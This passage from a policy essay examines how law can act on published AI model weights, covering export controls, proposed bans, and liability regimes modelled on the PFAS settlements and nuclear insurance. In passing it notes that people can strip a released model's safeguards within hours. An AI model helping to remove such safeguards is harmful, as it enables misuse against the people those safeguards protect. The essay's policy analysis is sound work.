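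These orders probably worked because each company held its models privately, knew who else had received them, and faced penalties for disobeying. The FTC still had to rely largely on the companies' word, since an outsider can't tell whether a file has been deleted or hidden on a spare drive. If Everalbum had published its weights, the FTC could have made it delete its own copy, but the order would not have bound the thousands of other people who might have downloaded them.

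### Why export rules mostly exempt published weights

The US directive that led Anthropic to shut down Fable 5 relied on export law, which barely applies to published weights. US export rules generally exclude software and technology that anyone can obtain and pass on freely, for instance from a public website. EU rules similarly exclude software in the public domain.

In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) extended the Commerce Department's export controls to the weights of some advanced models, but only closed ones. In May 2025 the department announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it.

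It makes sense to exempt published weights, because there is little point in requiring a licence to send someone a file they can download. But the exemption would have created an odd incentive to publish, since a company that needed a licence to give its weights to one foreign customer could have avoided the requirement by publishing them.

Governments can make exceptions to this exemption. Since 2020, US rules have controlled some computer files for making guns even after someone posts them online. An earlier attempt to control such files did not remove them from the internet. In May 2013, the State Department told Defense Distributed, a Texas group, to take down its design for a 3D-printed pistol. The group complied, but people had downloaded the files more than 100,000 times in two days, and copies remained on file-sharing sites. The group later sued, partly on free-speech grounds. American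 courts have sometimes treated computer code as protected speech, but it is unsettled whether model weights are protected too.

Export law can also restrict what a developer receives. Aaj TV's *US delays blacklisting DeepSeek, over 100 Chinese firms* (June 2026) reported that in 2025 a US government committee approved adding DeepSeek to the Entity List, a trade blacklist, but that officials had held off to avoid escalating tensions with China. A listing would not stop Americans from using weights that DeepSeek had already published.

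China is considering export limits on 23 AI-related technologies, including some advanced models, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *США запретили федеральным ведомствам использовать DeepSeek* (2026). If these rules covered publication, they could stop the release of some of the strongest open models, which might reduce the future supply of weights more than any American ban.

### Where the law can still act

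Once weights are public, governments can pressure the companies that make them convenient to use, most obviously hosting sites. A court order or a threat of liability can make a large site remove a model and search for renamed copies.

Cloud companies matter more for models as large as Kimi K3. A government could bar them from hosting a particular model, or require them to check who is renting enough chips to run it. In 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed making cloud companies verify their foreign customers' identities, though it doesn't appear to have finished the rule. These measures would do little about gpt-oss-120b, which fits on one chip. Cloud companies also can't easily tell which model a customer is running without looking at private data.

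Commercial users are easier to regulate than hobbyists because they have customers, auditors and insurers. The DeepSeek order uses this by making contractors check their own suppliers, and a bank regulator could do something similar. Such checks protect the businesses' customers from a faulty model, but they don't reach the people most likely to misuse a model deliberately, because those people aren't government contractors.

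Controls on advanced chips can slow the training of new models and make large ones more expensive to run. They don't affect chips that people already own, and they will matter less as running costs fall.

Finally, governments can punish misuse. Fraud and computer intrusion are crimes whichever model the offender used. Laws against them do not restrict lawful users, and neither does Britain's offence of adapting a model to create abuse imagery. But the police have to identify the offender, and a conviction does little to make up for a sufficiently large attack.

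### Would a ban work?

The case for restricting dangerous open models doesn't depend on a ban removing every copy. David Evan Harris, the researcher who had questioned Runway about Stable Diffusion 1.5, argued in IEEE Spectrum in 2024 for pausing new releases of such models until developers could meet safety requirements. Banning a model that was already public could still limit its use and development. Without popular hosting sites, cloud services and business users, fewer people would come across the model, and fewer programmers would work on making it faster or easier to use. Companies would also have less reason to release another.

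Opponents reply that a ban would mostly affect people who obey the law. A hospital that runs a model on its own computers to keep patients' records private would have to stop, while a criminal with a copy would keep using it. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI research group fast.ai, argued in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) that strict controls on models would be ineffective or counterproductive and would concentrate power. He preferred to regulate how people use models.

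A bill that Senator Josh Hawley introduced in January 2025 would have prohibited imports of Chinese AI technology. Critics pointed out that this might make downloading DeepSeek's weights a crime punishable by up to 20 years in prison. The bill doesn't appear to have passed. Such a law would probably catch far more students than spies, and enforcing it against individuals would require the government to monitor downloads or search private computers.

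Both sides could be right about different harms. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 90 casual and 10 determined people misuse a model. A ban that stops 80% of the casual group and none of the determined one reduces the number of misusers by 72%. If they all do equal harm, the harm also falls by 72%. But if each determined person does 50 times as much harm as a casual one, it falls by only 12%.

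Sexual deepfakes of classmates are probably closer to the first case, since many people who make them would give up if making them took real effort. Biological weapons are closer to the second, because one capable group could do most of the damage. So a ban on existing copies is likely to help less as the harm gets worse.

A ban on releasing a model in the first place doesn't have this weakness, since even a determined group can't download a file that nobody has published. To enforce it, the government only has to regulate the few developers who could train such a model, rather than search private computers. The ban would still deprive lawful users of the model, perhaps because of a danger that turned out to be small, and a developer in another country might publish a similar model a few months later.

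## PFAS and nuclear accidents: liability when harm exceeds compensation

A government that doesn't ban a release can still make the developer pay for the resulting harm through tort law, the part of civil law that lets people sue those who injure them. Tort law compensates victims and gives companies a financial reason to be careful. It can do both without anyone retrieving the product; for example, a court can award damages for a house fire even if the heater that started it is never found.

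Liability fails to compensate victims when they can't show who harmed them, when whoever is responsible can't pay, or when money can't make up for the loss. It also fails to deter a company that expects to escape paying, either because nobody will trace the harm to it or because the harm would cost far more than the company is worth.

### What 3M is paying for PFAS

PFAS are a large family of synthetic chemicals used in firefighting foam, non-stick pans and stain-resistant cloth. They break down so slowly that people call them "forever chemicals", and they have got into drinking water across the US. The American company 3M, which made them for decades, announced in 2000 that it would phase out some of the most worrying ones, but it did not agree to pay the country's public water suppliers until 2023.

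A federal court approved that settlement on March 29, 2024. Fortune (2024) reported that 3M would pay between $10.5 billion and $12.5 billion by 2036, depending on how much more contamination the suppliers found. 3M (2024) gives the present value of the expected payments as $10.3 billion, meaning what they are worth today given that most of the money arrives later. That figure therefore doesn't seem to be a minimum, although *Courts Give Final Approval for 3M Settlement to Address PFAS* (2024), a notice from ASDWA, an association of state drinking-water officials, uses it as the low end of a range with the same upper figure.

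If the total reaches $12.5 billion, 3M is scheduled to pay about $5.2 billion by the end of 2026 and the rest over the following ten years. Some suppliers left the settlement to seek their own settlements.

The $12.5 billion is probably less than the work will cost. In 2024 the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that meeting its new limits on PFAS in drinking water would cost about $1.5 billion a year. An earlier study for the American Water Works Association, which represents the suppliers, put the cost at more than $3.8 billion a year. Spread evenly over 14 years, the $12.5 billion comes to about $0.9 billion a year, or 60% of the agency's figure and less than a quarter of the association's. The payments also end in 2036, while suppliers will have to keep replacing their filters.

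The comparison is slightly unfair to 3M, because other companies also made PFAS and have agreed to pay water suppliers more than $2 billion. The agency has also moved to drop some of the limits, which would reduce the cost. But 3M's settlement pays for cleaning water and doesn't compensate people who became ill after drinking it. 3M was still defending lawsuits from landowners, landfill operators and firefighters in 2026.

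Victims can therefore receive compensation even when nobody can retrieve what was released, though the money arrives late and covers only part of the damage. The water suppliers also had advantages that victims of an AI model might not have. They could measure PFAS in their water, they knew what filters cost, few companies had made the chemicals, and 3M was rich enough to pay.

### Insurance for nuclear accidents

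A nuclear accident could easily bankrupt the company that caused it. The US dealt with this in 1957 through the Price-Anderson Act, which requires reactor owners to arrange money for compensation before any accident and, in return, limits their liability.

The owner of each nuclear site must buy the most liability insurance that the market offers, currently $500 million. If an accident does more damage than that, the owners of all the large reactors in the country share the excess, up to about $158 million per reactor. Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) sets out the layers:

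| Source of money | Who pays | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Insurance for the site | Insurers | $0.5 billion |
| Contributions after the accident | Owners of 95 reactors | $15.0 billion |
| 5% surcharge on the contributions | The same owners | about $0.75 billion |
| Anything further | Congress decides | No fixed amount |

The cap is therefore about $16.3 billion per accident. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Nuclear Operators' Third Party Liability Amounts and Financial Security Limits* (2026) gives slightly less, $15.35 billion plus a surcharge of up to $742.7 million, because it counts 94 reactors. It leaves out Unit 1 of California's San Onofre plant, which no longer runs but still takes part in the pool, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*.

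Reactor owners also have to accept all the liability for an accident and, after a severe release of radiation, give up most of their legal defences. This makes it much easier for victims to claim. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, insurers began paying evacuated families' living expenses almost immediately, and some families returned what they hadn't spent. The last lawsuit wasn't resolved until 2003. Insurers paid about $71 million in total, and no American accident has yet needed the shared contributions.

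After a larger accident, collecting the owners' full contributions would take more than six years, because each owner owes at most $24.7 million per reactor in any year. If damages exceeded the cap, Congress would decide whether victims got anything more, and the Act doesn't specify where the money would come from. Taxpayers or victims would bear the remaining losses.

The 2011 Fukushima disaster in Japan, in which three reactors melted down, has caused more than $90 billion in damages to the public, according to media reports that the Congressional Research Service cites. The Service calculates that the American liability cap for a similar accident would be $47.8 billion, since other reactor owners would contribute once for each damaged reactor.

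In Japan, the owner of a large reactor is liable without limit but is legally required to have only 120 billion yen of insurance or other security (around $0.8 billion at the late-2022 exchange rate). Fukushima's owner, TEPCO, could not have paid all the accident's victims by itself. TEPCO's *Financial Assistance from the Nuclear Damage Compensation and Decommissioning Facilitation Corporation* (2026) reports that by July 2026 the company had received 188.9 billion yen under its indemnity contracts with the government, and 11.5 trillion yen, about 60 times as much, from a state-backed body set up after the accident. The government expects to be repaid, but Claims Journal reported in 2022 that repayment was behind schedule and might take more than 40 years.

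Unlimited liability thus did little to raise the money, which came from the state. Critics of Price-Anderson call its cap an unjustified subsidy that protects the industry from the full cost of a major accident. That is fair, but removing the cap would not by itself give victims more to collect. Supporters reply that the act gives victims an assured source of compensation that ordinary lawsuits might not provide.

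### The judgment-proof problem

A company that can't pay for all the harm it might do also has too little reason to prevent it. Shavell (1986) analysed this mathematically in *The Judgment Proof Problem*. Someone is judgment-proof if they can't pay the full damages a court could award. A person with $30,000 loses the same amount whether the court orders them to pay $30,000 or $100,000, so the extra $70,000 doesn't affect their behaviour.

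Suppose that releasing a model has a 1-in-10,000 chance of causing $1 trillion in harm. The expected loss, which is the harm multiplied by its probability, is $100 million. If the developer is worth $50 billion, it can't lose more than that, so its expected loss is $5 million. Everyone else bears the other $95 million of expected loss.

Shavell's model expresses this more generally. Let *x* be what a company spends on care, *p*(*x*) the probability of an accident given that spending, *L* the harm and *A* the company's assets. The best level of care for society is the one that minimises

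*x* + *p*(*x*)*L*.

A company that cares only about its expected costs, and must pay for every accident it causes, instead minimises

*x* + *p*(*x*)*A*.

If *A* is smaller than *L*, the developer will usually spend too little on safety. Suppose a safety test in the example costs $4 million and halves the chance of disaster. It would reduce the total expected loss by $50 million but the developer's share by only $2.5 million, so the developer would skip it.

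The result can differ under a negligence rule, which makes a company pay only if it was careless. If a court would treat skipping the test as careless, running it removes the developer's whole expected liability of $5 million, so spending $4 million is worthwhile. Shavell found that negligence rules generally reduce the problem this way. But the court has to know what a careful developer would have done, which is hard to judge for a new technology. The rule also gives a careful developer no reason to cancel a release that is too dangerous even after testing.

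Compulsory insurance could help with both difficulties. If the developer had to insure against the full $1 trillion, its premium would be at least $100 million, and it would release the model only if the release was worth that much. It wouldn't buy such a policy voluntarily, because 95% of the premium would cover losses it would never have to pay. Insurers might also offer a discount for running the test.

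However, Shavell (2005) warns in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance* that compulsory insurance weakens the incentive to take care when insurers can't observe how careful a company is. A fully insured company then pays the same premium whether or not it is careful. Insurers can inspect a nuclear plant and study decades of accidents at other plants, but they have very little experience of AI disasters. They also couldn't cover a $1 trillion disaster, since that is 2,000 times the most the market offers for a nuclear site.

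Governments could instead allow only companies with a minimum level of assets to release dangerous models. This would exclude some small developers that could pay for the expected harm but not the worst case. Even the largest companies couldn't pay for every possible disaster.

Some harms can't be compensated with any amount of money. Relatives can sue over a death, but a pandemic might kill the relatives too, and an attack that brought down a government might leave no working court. If everyone died, nobody would be left to pay or collect damages. The threat of damages therefore does little to deter such harms, even when the developer is rich.

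### Tracing harm to an open model

Open weights make lawsuits harder even when the harm is small enough for the developer to pay. The victim first has to prove which model the offender used, and the text of a scam email rarely proves which model generated it. The provider of a hosted model may have a log of the conversation, but someone who runs a model at home can delete the conversation and the model file.

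Courts have occasionally relaxed this requirement. In 1980 the Supreme Court of California considered the case of women who had developed cancer because their mothers took a drug called DES during pregnancy. Decades later, the women couldn't find out which company had made their mothers' pills, so the court let them claim from the manufacturers in proportion to each one's market share. That was reasonable because the pills were essentially the same. AI models aren't equally dangerous, and nobody knows how often people use each one, so dividing the damages fairly would be difficult.

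Even if the victim can identify the model, the developer can argue that the crime would have happened without it. If four similar models were available, the offender would probably have used another. A court might still hold the developer liable, but this argument is stronger for the developer than for a driver who hit a pedestrian.

The developer can also blame the criminal. American courts often refuse to hold one person liable for another's deliberate crime, but they are more willing to impose liability when the risk of that crime is what made the first person's conduct careless. For example, a hotel that gives a stranger the key to a guest's room can't easily avoid liability for a theft by blaming the thief. A victim could argue that publishing a model able to plan an attack is similar. But the hotel endangered one guest and had no good reason to hand over the key, whereas a developer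 may have published the model for millions of lawful users.

If someone altered the model first, the developer will say it released a safe product that somebody else made dangerous. This defence should weaken as evidence accumulates that people can remove safeguards within hours, because a developer can hardly call the alteration unforeseeable. The person who removed the safeguards is probably more to blame, but may be a hobbyist with no money. The uploader of "miqu" was anonymous, and students did much of the work on Vicuna. A foreign company such as Moonshot AI may have plenty of money, but an American victim would struggle to collect it in China.

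A pool like the one for nuclear accidents could solve part of this. If every developer of a model with a certain dangerous ability had to contribute, victims would only need to show that an offender had used one of those models. Developers would also have a reason to watch one another. After Three Mile Island, American reactor operators set up an institute to inspect each other's plants, partly because an accident at one plant threatened them all. But an AI pool would have to collect from companies in several countries, and a developer that refused to join could still publish its weights. Developers would also have to keep contributing for as long as their models remained dangerous. The owner of the closed San Onofre reactor can still contribute, but a start-up that released a model in 2026 might not exist in 2036.

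### AI lawsuits so far

The best-known lawsuits over harm from AI concern hosted chatbots. Megan Garcia sued Character.AI and Google after her 14-year-old son killed himself following months of conversations with a Character.AI chatbot. In May 2025 a federal judge allowed most of her case to proceed, including claims that the app was a defective product. In January 2026 the companies agreed to settle her case and several similar ones, so no court decided whether the chatbot had caused her son's death. But the family knew which company to sue and could point to the conversations.

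No court appears to have made a developer pay for a crime that a stranger committed with its open weights. This could mean that such crimes are rare, that victims don't know a model was involved, or that lawyers expect to lose.

A California law in force since January 2026 bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law doesn't make it easier to show which model caused the harm, and defendants can still argue that they couldn't have foreseen the harm.

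### The EU's new product liability rules

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive (2024) explicitly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. It applies to products placed on the market from December 9, 2026. A manufacturer has to pay for harm caused by a defective product even if it wasn't careless. Member states can no longer cap a manufacturer's total liability, which the previous directive allowed.

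The directive also makes some cases easier to prove. A court can order a company to disclose relevant evidence, and can presume that the product was defective if the company refuses. If technical complexity makes the case excessively difficult to prove, the victim may need to show only that a defect, or its link to the harm, is likely. These rules would help someone injured by a known model, but they provide no way to identify a model that the offender has deleted.

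Manufacturers can normally avoid liability if the defect probably didn't exist when they released the product. They lose this defence if the defect comes from something they still controlled, such as a faulty update or the lack of a necessary security update. This exception fits a hosted model well, because its provider controls every change.

It is less clear how the rule applies to open weights. The directive's definition of control includes the ability to supply updates, and a developer can publish version 2 of an open model. But the recitals, which explain the directive's purpose, indicate that a manufacturer shouldn't be liable for harm that results from an owner's failure to install an update. A developer that publishes a good fix might therefore not be liable when someone keeps using version 1. The definition also covers changes by others that the manufacturer authorised, and most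 open licences allow people to modify the model. A victim could argue that the developer consented to the change that made the model dangerous. No court has had a chance to decide whether such general permission is enough. Without that consent, anyone who substantially modifies a product and then supplies it takes on the manufacturer's liability.

The directive doesn't cover free and open-source software that someone develops or supplies outside a commercial activity. A student who posts a model as a hobby therefore can't be liable under it, but a company that builds the model into a product it sells can be. Software isn't exempt just because it costs nothing, since a company that gives it away in exchange for personal data is usually acting commercially. Many cases will be harder to classify, such as a company that publishes free weights to attract customers to its paid service. A model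 whose licence bans certain uses may also not count as free and open-source.

Even for a commercial model, the directive covers only some kinds of harm. People can claim for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property that they don't use solely for work, and loss of data that they don't use for work at all. A company can't claim under the directive when a criminal locks its computers. Criminal misuse also doesn't necessarily make a model defective. The victim has to show that the model lacked the safety that people are entitled to expect, and it is unclear how much safety they may expect when anyone can remove the model's safeguards. The Commission proposed a separate directive to make negligence claims over AI easier, but withdrew it in 2025.

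### Making near misses expensive

Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that most of the expected harm from AI comes from catastrophes in which compensation wouldn't be feasible. He proposes charging developers for that risk earlier, through punitive damages, which courts award on top of compensation, in smaller cases.

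A near miss here is an incident that does limited harm but shows that the developer had risked something much worse. For example, a model might help someone attempt a biological attack that injures a few people but, by luck, doesn't spread.

In the earlier example, $95 million of the expected loss fell on people other than the developer. Suppose the release also has a 1% chance of a near miss that causes $10 million in harm. If a court added $9.5 billion in punitive damages for the near miss, the developer's expected cost would rise by 1% of that, or $95 million. A company worth $50 billion could pay, and would then have good reason to run the $4 million safety test, provided the test also made near misses less likely.

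American courts would almost certainly reject such an award today. The Supreme Court said in 2003 that the Constitution will rarely allow punitive damages of ten or more times the compensation, and $9.5 billion is 950 times $10 million. Weil acknowledges in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* that current law greatly limits punitive damages and requires victims to prove negligence.

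Weil would replace negligence with strict liability, under which developers would be liable for harm even if they had taken care. American law already applies strict liability to unusually dangerous activities, and in *Your AI Breaks It?* he gives the examples of blasting with dynamite and keeping a pet tiger. According to an announcement for his February talk (Harvard College, 2026), developers would also have to carry more insurance as their models' potentially dangerous abilities increased.

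The proposal's most obvious weakness is that, to set the award, a court would have to estimate the probability of a disaster that has never happened. Reasonable experts might disagree by a factor of a thousand. Weil could reply that ignoring the risk amounts to estimating it at zero, which is probably worse. But a developer can't plan around a penalty that might be $10 million or $10 billion.

Developers might also learn to avoid near misses without reducing the risk of catastrophe. A company could block clumsy attacks by amateurs, which lead to lawsuits, and do little about skilled attackers. In the comments on *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil acknowledges this danger and answers that damages should depend heavily on how closely the small harm is linked to the large one, so that preventing the small harm also tends to prevent the large one.

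Some catastrophes may happen without a near miss first. In a post for the Institute for Law & AI, Weil concedes that liability works badly for these. He also writes that a court couldn't sensibly hold a leading developer liable for progress that pushed competitors to move faster and take less care.

After a near miss with a hosted model, the provider can change the model before anything worse happens. If the weights are public, the award punishes the developer and warns others, but the same model remains available for a second attempt. The proposal can still make developers more careful before release if they fear the award enough, but no award can follow a near miss that nobody traces to a model.

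Full liability could also prevent releases that do more good than harm. A company that gives away its weights earns only a small part of the value they provide to researchers, hospitals and small businesses. If it had to pay for all the harm, it would publish too little. Governments could correct this by subsidising useful releases, though they would need to be able to identify them.

### Approval before release

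The main alternative is to require a regulator's approval before a developer can publish the weights of certain models. This requirement doesn't depend on the developer's wealth, or on anyone later proving which model an offender used. Shavell lists safety regulation as a remedy for the judgment-proof problem, but adds that it works only as well as the regulator's rules. A regulator that knows less than the developer may block a harmless model or approve a dangerous one. Regulation also doesn't charge companies for the risk that remains after they follow the rules.

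Lawyers disagree about whether liability or regulation should come first. Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung argue that tort law should mostly fill gaps until governments regulate advanced AI properly. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, replies that liability deals directly with the central problem, which is that developers create risks for other people. Liability also lets a developer use what it knows about its own model, whereas a regulator has to find that out.

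Weil's argument is strongest for hosted models and for harms whose damages a company can afford to pay, and weaker for open weights, because much of the harm would be hard to trace. Requiring approval seems better suited to the few models that could help cause a disaster, provided the regulator can test them properly. It would be excessive for the thousands of small models that people publish every day, for which ordinary liability is probably enough.

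Shavell suggests that combining liability and regulation would probably be best, since each is imperfect. American nuclear plants need both insurance and a licence to operate, and the regulator can order a plant to shut down if it should not have been licensed. A regulator that wrongly approved the release of a model's weights could not correct the mistake so easily.
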